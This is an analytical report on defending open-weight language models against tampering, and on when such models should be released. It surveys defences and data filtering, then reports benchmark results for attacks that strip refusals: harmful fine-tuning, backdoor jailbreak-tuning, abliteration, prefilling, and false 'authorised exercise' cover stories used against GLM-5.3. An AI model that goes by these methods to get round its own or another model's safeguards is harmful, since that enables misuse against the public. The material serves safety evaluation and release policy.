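One possible reason for TAR's failures is that real attackers train for much longer than 64 steps. TAR needs a new simulated attack for every adjustment in its outer loop, so simulating longer attacks quickly takes too much compute. PATCHER, the method in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks*, runs one long simulated attack and records how far it moved each weight. It then reuses this record, the "attack vector", for many defensive steps, each time adding it to the current weights and training the model to give safe answers anyway. It also trains the model without the vector so that the published version stays safe.

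The main experiments used a small Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on one set of harmful examples, the PATCHER model complied with 18% of the requests in a standard test, compared with 56% for a model with plain fine-tuning and 91% for one trained with TAR. After fine-tuning on another set, the PATCHER model complied with 71%, compared with 76% for plain fine-tuning. The paper's headline result, a reduction of more than two thirds, comes from the first set, but an attacker could use the second. PATCHER also protects only the model's refusals, so a successful attack still gives access to everything the model knows.

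Rosati, Zeng and their co-authors designed a method called SpecDef to try to slow an attacker's training without simulating any attacks. Training moves the weights downhill on a surface whose height is the model's error. Where the surface curves sharply, large steps overshoot, so the attacker has to take more, smaller steps. Even with the most efficient training method of this type, quadrupling the curvature doubles the number of steps in the standard guarantee. SpecDef stretches some of the weights to increase the curvature and adds layers that cancel the effect on the model's answers, so users notice no difference until they try to train the model. Applying SpecDef to ten layers of OpenAI's smaller open-weight model took less than 15 seconds.

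The same paper proves that an attacker who understands SpecDef, or any of a broad class of defences that work by slowing training, can restore normal training speed with modest effort. These methods may still stop a business from weakening safeguards by accident, but they won't stop an expert from removing them deliberately.

SEAM, a method from 2025, ties harmful and harmless tasks together in the weights, so that fine-tuning the model for harm also degrades its general performance. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested both SEAM and TAR and found them susceptible to simple attacks.

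All these defences are meant to hide or guard knowledge that the model already has, and an attacker needs to find only one way to recover it.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Developers can instead keep the model from ever learning the material. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training language models from scratch on ordinary web text, with and without biology documents that might help someone make a weapon.

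The filter has two stages, because reading hundreds of millions of documents closely would take too much computing power. A language model first listed terms characteristic of the subject, drawing on 24,453 documents about it. The filter passes any document with fewer than two of these terms, and more than nine in ten documents passed this way. A second program, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, can then judge the rest by their content, so that harmless documents aren't discarded for their vocabulary alone. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training. The strictest version skipped the second stage and discarded every document with two or more of the terms, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training.

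Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. On the missing subject, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing when judging possible answers one at a time, and they did no worse on tests of unrelated abilities. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them on that subject for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with circuit breaking did. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly eroded circuit breaking but had no effect on what the filtered models knew about the subject.

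If a model never learned the dangerous knowledge, an attacker must supply that knowledge as well as the training. The training isn't much of a barrier, since the full attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of training steps may cost only tens of dollars. O'Brien and colleagues see the difficulty of collecting good material as a more promising barrier. Building the WMDP tests and their training texts cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble. But once one group has done the work, it can publish the retrained model for everyone else.

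A filtered model can still use facts that an attacker puts in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and asked them with and without the summary in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when they had the summary. This matters because people now routinely connect models to search tools or give them whole documents. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it fail even when the prompt included the summary, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied a document.

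How much an attacker gains from this is less clear. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document could read it without a model's help. A model might still save that person a lot of time by explaining the document and applying it to their problem. Human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, and the same may be true of models, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test in large models.

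The *Deep Ignorance* result may not hold for larger, more capable models. The models it tested were small, and weak for their size, while GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many. Casper and colleagues also report that one attempt at filtering for OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective, and that developers publish too little about their filters for anyone to work out why.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compared removing whole documents from the training data with removing only the relevant words within them, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In models of 1.8 billion parameters, an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens to undo word removal as to undo the unlearning method RMU, but only 1.5 times as many to undo document removal. Filtering's lead over unlearning grew with model size, but larger models,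 whichever defence they had, also needed less text relative to their training compute to relearn the missing subject.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical text out of the training data, then took one training step in reverse on some of that text after every 50 ordinary steps. This lowers the model's ability on a subject that it might otherwise pick up from related material. Reversed training tends to damage a finished model widely, but here the damage stayed mostly within medicine, probably because the model kept relearning everything else. In a model of about one billion parameters, an attacker needed 20 times as much medical text to undo this as to undo filtering alone.

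In absolute terms, that was an increase from 0.1 million to 2.1 million tokens, or roughly the text of 15 to 20 books. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* because the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi counted tokens until the model predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size, while O'Brien and colleagues looked at answers to test questions. On medical questions, DETER's advantage over removing individual words had disappeared by the end of the longest attacks. A developer of a large model can't use either study to predict how long its own filter would last.

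Rosati, Carbo and colleagues found in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026) that the filtered *Deep Ignorance* model's advantage in a fine-tuning attack can vanish or reverse. Their runs lasted fewer than 300 steps, so they don't replace the original 10,000-step results. But they show that filtering dangerous text out of the training data isn't enough for a developer to promise that dangerous knowledge will be slow to recover.

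Teaching the model falsehoods about biology worked less well than leaving information out. O'Brien and colleagues had another AI model rewrite the biology documents with wrong information, and mixed the rewritten documents into the last phase of training. The filtered models often scored higher on the biology test afterwards. The researchers suspect that even false text made the models more familiar with biology, which helped them guess.

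Developers of gene and protein models already rely on filtering training data. Evo 2's training data leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and ESM3-open's leaves out a large set of viral proteins. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) lists the tamper resistance of such models as an open question and cites evidence that fine-tuning Evo 2 on the excluded genomes can improve some abilities that have dangerous uses.

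### Removing facts and removing skills

Filtering worked in *Deep Ignorance* because the material was specific. A model can't state which mutations made a certain virus spread through the air unless that information was in its training data, and only a small share of documents contain it. A developer can remove those documents and keep the rest of the biology data.

Filtering training data does not work for general tendencies. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, their models were sometimes easier to prompt into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can remove precise facts but not tendencies such as rudeness or complying with any request, because a model can show those without any specific knowledge.

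Hacking is different from both because a model needs almost all the same skills to build an exploit as to fix an ordinary bug. It has to read code, follow how the program handles its input, spot an assumption that might be wrong, write code of its own, run it and learn from the failure. A filter could remove hacking tutorials and descriptions of past attacks, but the model would still learn these skills from ordinary software. Removing enough to prevent that would make the model useless for programming, which is one of the main things customers pay for. Casper and colleagues list the overlap between attacking and defending software as an unsolved problem for filtering.

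A model can gain cyber capability late in development, as GLM-5.3 did. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and every improvement comes from post-training, the training that follows pretraining. Z.ai wrote that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" as it expanded post-training. The largest gains were in building exploits, where the model more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores.

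In this stage, Z.ai trained the model mostly through trial and error rather than by having it imitate documents. The model attempted tasks in simulated workspaces, a separate program graded the attempts, and training made the successful approaches more likely. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, practice on security tasks made the model better at finding flaws, as Z.ai intended. But its ability to turn flaws into working exploits grew well beyond what Z.ai had aimed for.

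Both models had the same pretraining, so a filter on pretraining data can't explain the difference between them. But Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on security tasks, so the result doesn't show that ordinary programming practice alone would have produced the same skill. Leaving those tasks out might have slowed the model's improvement. Z.ai also didn't report training a version pretrained without material about exploits, which might have improved more slowly or reached a lower limit. The safest assumption is that a developer can filter carefully, test the base model, find little to worry about, and still end up some months later with a model that is good at hacking.

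An attacker who wants to restore a model's missing biology knowledge needs expert text, and may need a laboratory to check whether the model's new answers are right. But they can test a software exploit by running it, so an attacker with enough computing power could let a model practise and improve without experts. For a model the size of GLM-5.3 this would be expensive, which probably limits it to well-funded groups for now.

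Hacking depends more on skills and biology more on facts, but each field requires some of both. A hacker may need the details of a known flaw, and a biologist has to be able to work out why an experiment failed. WMDP's multiple-choice questions mostly measure facts in both fields. TAR lowered the cybersecurity score to 29.5%, but a model that fails the test may still be able to find a flaw in a program it can run and inspect. Low scores are therefore better evidence of safety in biology than in hacking, though they are incomplete evidence in both.

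Developers who want to publish a strong programming model must therefore rely mainly on refusals and the defences around them, which are the safeguards attackers can remove most easily. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights to work on such safeguards but acknowledged, according to Axios, that it would have no control over how people modified or used the model after the release.

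## Testing the safeguards and deciding whether to release

A developer who relies on refusals needs to know how long they will last once strangers can alter the model. Ordinary safety tests can't show this, because the tester only sends the finished model harmful requests, perhaps with misleading wording, and counts the refusals. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) used jailbreak prompts of this kind in its safeguard tests. In a tamper test, the tester alters the model before sending the requests, as an attacker with the weights could.

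### Setting up a tamper test

The tester first has to specify the attacker's budget, data and skill. The budget limits the attacker's computing power and number of attempts. The data might be ten harmful examples or a large expert collection. Skill determines whether the attacker runs a published tool once with its standard settings or keeps adjusting it until it works. Without these details, a claim that a safeguard "resists 1,000 training steps" means little, because an attacker who takes larger steps or has better examples may need far fewer.

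*TamperBench* assumes that the attacker has complete access to the weights and looks for the most damage they can do. After each attack, it measures harmfulness with StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests with an automatic grader. The grader scores each answer from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. The paper also measures general ability after each attack, using 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

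The second measurement is necessary because an attack can ruin the model. When the researchers chose attack settings for harmfulness alone, the MMLU-Pro score of one model, Qwen3-8B, fell from 59% to 18%. A model in that state may agree to every request and be of little use for any of them. They therefore ignored any attack that cost a model more than a tenth of its original score. The reported result for each model is the worst one left:

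$$H_{\max}(w) = \max_{A,\,s}\; H\big(A_s(w)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad G\big(A_s(w)\big) \ge 0.9\,G(w)$$

Here $w$ stands for the published weights, $A$ for an attack, $s$ for its settings and $A_s(w)$ for the weights after the attack. The harmfulness score is $H$ and the general-ability score is $G$.

The maximum covers only the attacks that testers tried. Adding attacks or settings can raise it but never lower it, so a tamper test can prove that a safeguard fails but not that it holds. A good result is stronger evidence the harder testers tried to break the safeguard.

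### What happened to 21 models

*TamperBench* tested nine attacks on 21 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. For each pairing of model and attack, a search program tried 40 combinations of settings. For every model, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74 while preserving the model's general ability. Among models of 7 to 8 billion parameters without special defences, the worst scores were between 0.86 and 0.90.

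Several quite different attacks worked almost equally well:

| Attack | What the attacker does | Average harmfulness afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuning, competing objectives | Fine-tunes on harmful examples that also contain jailbreak wording | 0.84 |
| Full fine-tuning | Adjusts all the weights on harmful examples | 0.82 |
| Parameter-efficient fine-tuning | Trains a small set of added weights on harmful examples | 0.81 |
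| Jailbreak-tuning, backdoor | Ties the harmful behaviour to a trigger in the prompt | 0.79 |
| Multilingual fine-tuning | Uses harmful examples in other languages | 0.76 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, style | Ties the harmful behaviour to a style of writing | 0.76 |

The first attack was the most effective on 14 of the 21 models. The others were nearly as effective, so an attacker would lose little if a defence stopped only the first. Two of the other attacks imitated a business that fine-tunes a model on harmless data, and these also made models more harmful.

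In a smaller trial, a larger model did no better. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning with 64 harmful examples and 30 combinations of settings brought Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the version with 8 billion. The larger version is still far smaller than GLM-5.3, but these results give no evidence that size alone protects a model's refusals.

The scores can be misleading because they combine a model's willingness to answer with the quality of its answers. Llama models trained to follow instructions usually scored higher on harmfulness than the base models they came from, because they gave better answers while refusing about as often. A developer comparing an old model with a new one could therefore see a higher score for the new model after tampering, even if refusals are equally easy to remove from both.

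Special defences made little difference. The researchers tested five defended versions of Llama 3 that other teams had published, then applied seven defences themselves to each of three models. Four of the seven left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended score on the two post-trained models. Two others severely damaged the Llama models' general ability without preventing the harm. The published TAR model, which had been trained against simulated attacks, reduced the worst harmfulness score by 0.12. But its MMLU-Pro score was about 18% before any attack, compared with 45% for the ordinary model. About 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers.

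*TamperBench* tested only defences that make a model refuse. Its results don't apply to models that never learned the dangerous material. Those models need a test of how much of it an attacker can teach them.

### Why one weak attack proves little

Defences often fail against attackers stronger than their designers had in mind. To see how much this matters, *TamperBench* tuned the settings of Booster, a defence that trains a model to weaken the effect of harmful fine-tuning, against a deliberately weak attack. The attack used at most 64 training steps, and only 2% of the examples in its data were harmful.

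After the weak attack, Qwen3-8B's harmfulness was 0.07 with the Booster defence and 0.56 without it. After a full-strength attack, the defended model's harmfulness reached at least 0.82. A developer who published only the first result would have reported a real measurement but misled readers about the risk.

Earlier claims of durability failed under small changes to the tests. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) repeated published tests of TAR and of RepNoise, a defence that scrambles a model's internal representations of harmful material. Sometimes a different random seed, which changes details such as the order of the training examples, was enough to break a defence. Small changes to the training settings or prompt format had similar effects. An attacker can make such changes with almost no effort, and might make some by accident.

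Papers that propose defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but Casper and colleagues found resistance to only several hundred when outsiders did the testing. This gap can arise without dishonesty, because someone who has spent a year building a defence knows which attacks it handles and tends to test those. Attackers have no reason to favour those attacks, and they can stop at the first method that works.

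### Tampering without any training

Counting training steps misses attackers who don't train the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* tested two such attacks on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The first, abliteration, works because a model's internal numbers differ in a fairly consistent way between requests it refuses and requests it answers. The attacker estimates that difference and edits the weights to cancel it. In the second, prefilling, the attacker leaves the weights unchanged and writes the opening words of a helpful answer, which the model tends to continue.

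Prefilling had a small effect on these models, but abliteration usually worked very well. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded before and after abliteration on three standard sets of requests.

| Set of requests | Ordinary refusal training | With SEAM added | With TAR added |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
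| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

SEAM, which is supposed to make harmful fine-tuning damage the whole model, gave almost no protection on two of the three sets, which makes sense because abliteration involves no fine-tuning. TAR held up better, but it is unclear by how much, because the paper gives conflicting success rates for the full attack on the last two sets. It reports 62% and 33% in one place and 68% and 77% in another. The researchers also trained TAR against simulated attacks of 4 to 16 steps, far fewer than the 64 in the original work.

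The success rates depend heavily on how many attempts the attacker makes. The researchers tried 96 versions of abliteration and counted a request as successful if any version produced a harmful answer. On BeaverTails, a single version chosen at random succeeded against SEAM 4% of the time. With 20 random versions the success rate was 39%, and with all 96 it was 73%. A tester who tried only one version could have wrongly concluded that SEAM resists abliteration.

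Counting the best of 96 attempts overstates the attack in one respect, since a real attacker would have to read through many answers to find the good one. But attackers can reduce this work by first testing the versions on a separate group of requests. When the researchers did this, the most promising version succeeded 58% of the time on BeaverTails, 84% on AdvBench and only 8% on HarmBench. Picking the best five versions raised the HarmBench figure to 90%.

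The researchers also tried adding abliteration to the attacks simulated during training, but this reduced success rates by only 10% to 20%. It also means the defender is again preparing for known methods while the attacker looks for another.

### Malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss

If refusals can be removed this easily, the decision to release depends mainly on what the model can do without them. Measuring how often a model complies with harmful requests doesn't show this, because a small model may comply with a request to design a weapon but produce nonsense. For testing, the developer needs to remove the refusals itself, then measure and preferably increase the model's dangerous abilities.

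Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in 2025, OpenAI tested the model using a method that Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They first used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, while its scores on general tests held up.

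They then trained the model separately for the two dangers that worried them most. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them with access to a web browser. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. The model worked on these as an agent, writing code, running it and trying again.

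OpenAI tested its own model by trying to make it dangerous with some of the best training methods in the world, which few criminals could match. The test is therefore much closer to a worst case than fine-tuning on a few harmful examples would be, although a well-funded state might have better data on weapons.

The researchers compared the maliciously trained gpt-oss with other models, including OpenAI's closed-weight o3. OpenAI's safety policy defines a "High" level of capability, above which a model could make severe harm significantly easier. OpenAI had placed o3 below that level in both biology and hacking, and the maliciously trained gpt-oss did worse than o3. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field, even after this training.

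OpenAI also compared the maliciously trained gpt-oss with open-weight models that people could already download, including DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. On most of the biology tests, at least one of these models came close to its performance with no special training. OpenAI acknowledged that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological ability available in open models but concluded that the increase would not be substantial. Three groups of outside experts reviewed the method and suggested changes, many of which OpenAI adopted. The findings contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

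The finding that gpt-oss is weaker than o3 suggests only that it falls below the level OpenAI considers severe. It does not show that adding gpt-oss to the existing open models is harmless, because people used o3 through a service with filters, logs and bans. The comparison with R1 and the other open models addresses what an attacker gains from the release.

That second comparison was cautious in that OpenAI compared the most dangerous version of its own model with ordinary versions of rivals' models, which malicious training would probably have improved too. But it was too generous because test scores don't reflect how many people can run each model. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120b to run on a single high-end chip, while R1 and Kimi K2 have several times as many parameters and need a server full of such chips. If two models have the same score but many more people can run one of them, that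 one adds more risk.

### Marginal risk and small steps

OpenAI's second comparison is an estimate of marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. If $R(E)$ is the expected harm with the existing models $E$, the marginal risk of a new model $m$ is:

$$M(m) = R(E \cup \{m\}) - R(E)$$

There is a strong case for comparing a new model's risks with those of models already available. If attackers can already download an equivalent model that is just as cheap to run, withholding a second one deprives honest users of its benefits and protects almost nobody. A developer that ignored existing models would also have to count harms that textbooks and search engines already make possible, and could hardly release anything.

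However, every release changes $E$ for the next developer. Suppose each company may publish a model only if it raises an attacker's chance of success by no more than three percentage points over the best open model available at the time. If ten companies in turn each add two points, all ten pass, and the attacker's chance rises by 20 points without anyone having decided that a 20-point rise was acceptable.

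Marginal reasoning on its own therefore lets risk rise in small steps. A limit that stays fixed as models improve can prevent this. OpenAI used its High level as such a limit, and gpt-oss had to stay below it as well as add little risk beyond that of existing models. But under its April 2025 safety policy, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The conditions include announcing the change publicly and not meaningfully increasing the overall risk of severe harm. Even with these conditions, a competitor's release can loosen the limit as well as raise the baseline for judging marginal risk.

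A developer could compare a new model with the current best open model and with the best one from a fixed earlier date. The first comparison estimates what this release adds. The second tracks the total change from all releases since that date, which a government or industry body could act on even if no single company is responsible for most of it.

Marginal risk also depends on when it is measured, because a released model stays available while training methods and tools improve. GLM-5.3, for example, became better at hacking through further training of the base model it shares with GLM-5.2. Testing GLM-5.2 as released, or with only its refusals removed, would have missed what the same base could learn to do. Malicious fine-tuning might have revealed it, but only if the testers had trained the model extensively on security tasks, as Z.ai did.

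### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

On August 14, 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. During that time, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that the most sensitive cybersecurity functions were at first limited to partners and verified users. After the two weeks, Z.ai published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets people use and alter them for almost any purpose.

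eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese company had publicly cited safety as the reason for delaying open weights.

Security researchers had also been using the model to find software flaws in trials. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) lists Tsinghua and Nankai universities among the participants, along with several Chinese security companies, including Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. Participants found 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, more than 1,000 of them medium or high risk. Z.ai started a public ledger of the findings alongside the announcement. Such early access can leave defenders better off even if every safeguard on the model later fails, provided the software's owners fix the flaws in time.

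The safeguards were less suited to an open release. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) lists screening of risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of every downloaded copy. Two weeks of work on all three could have made the hosted model considerably safer without making the downloaded one much safer.

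A month after GLM-5.3 was released, researchers at Anthropic tested its safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that simple techniques bypassed them between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

The blog post *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) goes through Anthropic's figures and breaks the result down by method. Anthropic ran each method 50 times.

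| Method | How often GLM-5.3 complied | What happened with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model that the attack is an authorised exercise | 64% | Claude refused |
| Writing the start of the model's reasoning for it | 92% | Anthropic's service doesn't allow this |
| Abliteration | 100% | Nobody outside Anthropic has the weights |

The first row and the last two rows show different problems. A false cover story needs no access to the weights and would work on a hosted model with equally weak refusals. Better training could have brought the 64% down, and Claude's refusals suggest that such training is possible, but no refusal training has been shown to prevent the 100%. Claude is safe from abliteration because Anthropic keeps the weights, and a published copy of Claude might well do as badly as GLM-5.3. The comparison is good evidence that closed weights protect a model, but much weaker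 evidence that Anthropic knows how to build refusals that survive a release.

Abliterating GLM-5.3 took Anthropic about 2,200 hours of chip time, or roughly $4,400. The model refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests before the change and between 2% and 12% afterwards. Its answers to science questions got no worse. Anthropic estimated that an experienced team could do the same for about $1,200. Most attackers would not need to spend that, because altered versions of GLM-5.3 appeared online within days of the release. They would still need data-centre hardware to run one, but they can rent it.

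Fasano and colleagues describe the release as one "without meaningful safeguards". That fairly describes the downloadable model's resistance to a determined attacker, but it leaves out Z.ai's two-week delay and the refusals that an ordinary user would meet. Anthropic sells a competing product and benefits when customers think open models are dangerous, as Vonk points out. Its tests were simulations, so the percentages measure how often the model went along with an attack rather than how often a real attack would succeed. But the main finding agrees with the academic work on smaller models, and anyone with the weights and a few thousand dollars can check it.

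### Releasing in stages

Z.ai used a short version of tiered release, in which a developer widens access in stages and uses each stage to decide on the next.

| Stage | What the developer can learn | What it can still undo |
|---|---|---|
| Internal tests, including malicious fine-tuning | What the model can do without refusals | Everything |
| Access for vetted partners | Which flaws the model finds in real software, and how well it helps defenders | It can end a partner's access |
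| A hosted service for the public | How people try to misuse the model, and which attempts get past the filters | It can block users, improve the filters or withdraw the model |
| Published weights | Only what users choose to report or publish | Nothing that affects existing copies |

The stages are valuable because the developer can stop after any of the first three. OpenAI and Anthropic do this with their strongest cyber models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that Z.ai's restrictions were temporary. Once the weights were public, an attacker whom Z.ai had rejected as a partner could download the model.

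A temporary restriction can still be worthwhile if defenders use the time. But a hosted trial is a poor guide to misuse after the weights are released, because the hosted service has filters and logging that the downloaded model won't have. If two weeks pass without apparent misuse of GLM-5.3, it might be because nobody wanted to misuse it, or because the people who did were waiting for the weights. Extending the trial doesn't solve this, so developers have to get the missing evidence from tamper tests and malicious fine-tuning.

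Before it had the results, Z.ai also announced roughly how long the review would last. To outsiders, a review with a fixed end looks more like preparation for a release than a way to decide whether to release, even if the company is willing to change the schedule. Z.ai would have told the public more by saying which findings would lead it to keep the weights closed.

### What a release decision should require

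The developer should assume that capable attackers will remove the model's refusals, and should judge the model by how it performs without them. Refusals can stop some casual misuse, particularly if the model is too large for most people to alter, but they should not be used to justify releasing a model that would otherwise be too dangerous. Removing them from a model like GLM-5.3 costs a few thousand dollars, which is too small a barrier to justify release.

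To measure what a model can do without refusals, the developer should fine-tune it for malicious use, applying its best methods in each field where the model might do serious harm. The budget should reflect what a well-funded group could spend over the years in which people will use the model. For hacking, the fine-tuning should include extended practice on security tasks, which Z.ai used to make GLM-5.3 better at finding vulnerabilities. If a small company cannot afford this test, a government institute or a group of developers could run it, so that attackers are not the first to do so.

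If the developer claims that a safeguard resists tampering, outsiders should test the claim before the release, because developers have a schedule to keep and naturally want to stop looking for weaknesses once a defence looks good. The testers need to be free to choose their own attacks, including ones that involve no training, and should report the worst result along with the budget, data and number of attempts behind it.

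The developer then needs to compare the results with a fixed limit and with the open models already available, accounting for what each costs to run. OpenAI could argue that gpt-oss added little because similar models were already available. Z.ai could not have made that argument about hacking, since CAISI called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date". The developer of a model that is clearly more capable than the others has to show that the benefits justify the added risk, or that defenders have already dealt with enough of it. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can help people secure their systems. The number of flaws found during the partner stage that have been repaired would be better evidence of defenders' progress than the number of days that have passed.

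Finally, the developer should publish its assessment before the weights, while criticism can still change the decision to release. Developers rarely do this. *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news article about Chinese AI companies, reports that only nine of 857 releases had a public risk assessment before launch.

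## Limiting where released weights can run

An attacker who has stripped the refusals from GLM-5.3 still needs hardware to run it. Few people own enough, so most would depend on a company that stores the model file, runs the model for customers, or rents out chips. Checks at these companies matter more for large models than for small ones, which people can run on their own machines.

### The hardware a copy needs

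A chip computes quickly only with weights that are in its own memory. The space they take up depends on how many there are and how precisely the user stores each one:

$$\text{memory in bytes} = N \times \frac{b}{8}$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights and $b$ is the number of bits per weight. People often run large models at 8 bits per weight, or round the weights to 4 bits, which halves the memory and usually reduces quality somewhat. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, so it takes up 753 GB at 8 bits and about 377 GB at 4. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, holds 80 GB, so running GLM-5.3 takes at least ten H100s at 8 bits or five at 4.

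| Model | Weights | Memory at 8 bits | Memory at 4 bits | Fewest 80 GB chips (8 bits / 4 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB | 35 / 18 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 753 GB | 377 GB | 10 / 5 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 320 billion | 320 GB | 160 GB | 4 / 2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | about 120 billion | 120 GB | 60 GB | 2 / 1 |
| The smaller Llama 3 | 8 billion | 8 GB | 4 GB | None: a good laptop is enough |

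These chip counts are minimums, because the chips also need working memory for the text in progress, which can reach a million tokens for GLM-5.3. Newer chips have more memory, so fewer are needed. Three Nvidia B300s, with 288 GB each, could hold GLM-5.3 at 8 bits.

GLM-5.3 uses only 40 billion of its weights for each token, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. This cuts the arithmetic to about a nineteenth of what using every weight would require, but it doesn't reduce the memory needed, because the next token may use different weights. Using fewer weights per token also makes slower, cheaper hardware more practical. At 4 bits per weight, the machine has to read about 20 GB per token, so a server whose ordinary memory delivers 200 GB per second could produce up to ten tokens per second without special chips. That is too slow for a business with many customers, but one person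 could leave it working overnight.

Renting chips is easier. Anthropic's costs for removing GLM-5.3's refusals work out to about $2 per chip per hour. At that rate, ten chips cost $480 a day, which would deter a curious teenager but not a ransomware gang.

The amount of hardware an attacker needs also falls as smaller models improve. In biology, OpenAI's maliciously trained gpt-oss-120b slightly outperformed much larger open models that were less than three months old. The special training helped, and the comparison covers only one field, so it doesn't show how quickly small models catch up in general. They may take longer to catch up at hacking, which requires an agent to stay focused through a long task. Still, the size of today's best open model doesn't reliably predict the hardware an attacker will need next year.

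### Download sites

A site that stores models can check who uploads and downloads a file. Hugging Face lets publishers ask for contact details and agreement to a licence before a download, and Meta has done this with Llama. The site can also look for copies of a file it has removed by comparing hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. But changing a single weight changes the hash, so this finds only exact copies. The site can find more by reading model descriptions, since people who publish a model without refusals usually advertise it. It could also test each new model with harmful requests, but this would be a large job. Hugging Face already held more than 200,000 text-generation models when the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* came out in 2025.

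Any checks the sites ran in August did not stop altered versions of GLM-5.3 from appearing within days. Contact details would have helped little, because one person with a valid account can download the file and share it elsewhere. Moonshot's terms for Kimi K3 expressly let people copy, modify and distribute it, according to *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026). Someone turned away by one site can use another site or a file-sharing network, or find the model under a new name. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, warned that companies can adapt and rename a model and build it into products without disclosing its origin.

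### Companies that run models for customers

A hosting company runs the model on its own chips and sells access to it, so it can restore most of the controls lost in an open release, even if the developer took no precautions.

Some opponents of export controls would put more of the effort into limiting where released weights can run. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that the firms providing access to models are often best placed to act. The International Center for Law & Economics similarly points to cloud services, identity systems and monitoring tools as the places where AI systems interact with the world.

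Hosts decide how closely to watch their customers. GLM-5.3's licence doesn't require hosts to install Z.ai's filters, and hosts did not stop the research group Epoch AI from running a test on the Firefox browser through their services. Just Security suggests that the US standards agency NIST write tests for models, which cloud providers would adopt first because large customers and auditors expect them. Government contracts can make NIST's guidelines binding, though NIST itself can't. NIST's rules for protecting sensitive information started as guidance and are now a condition for defence contractors.

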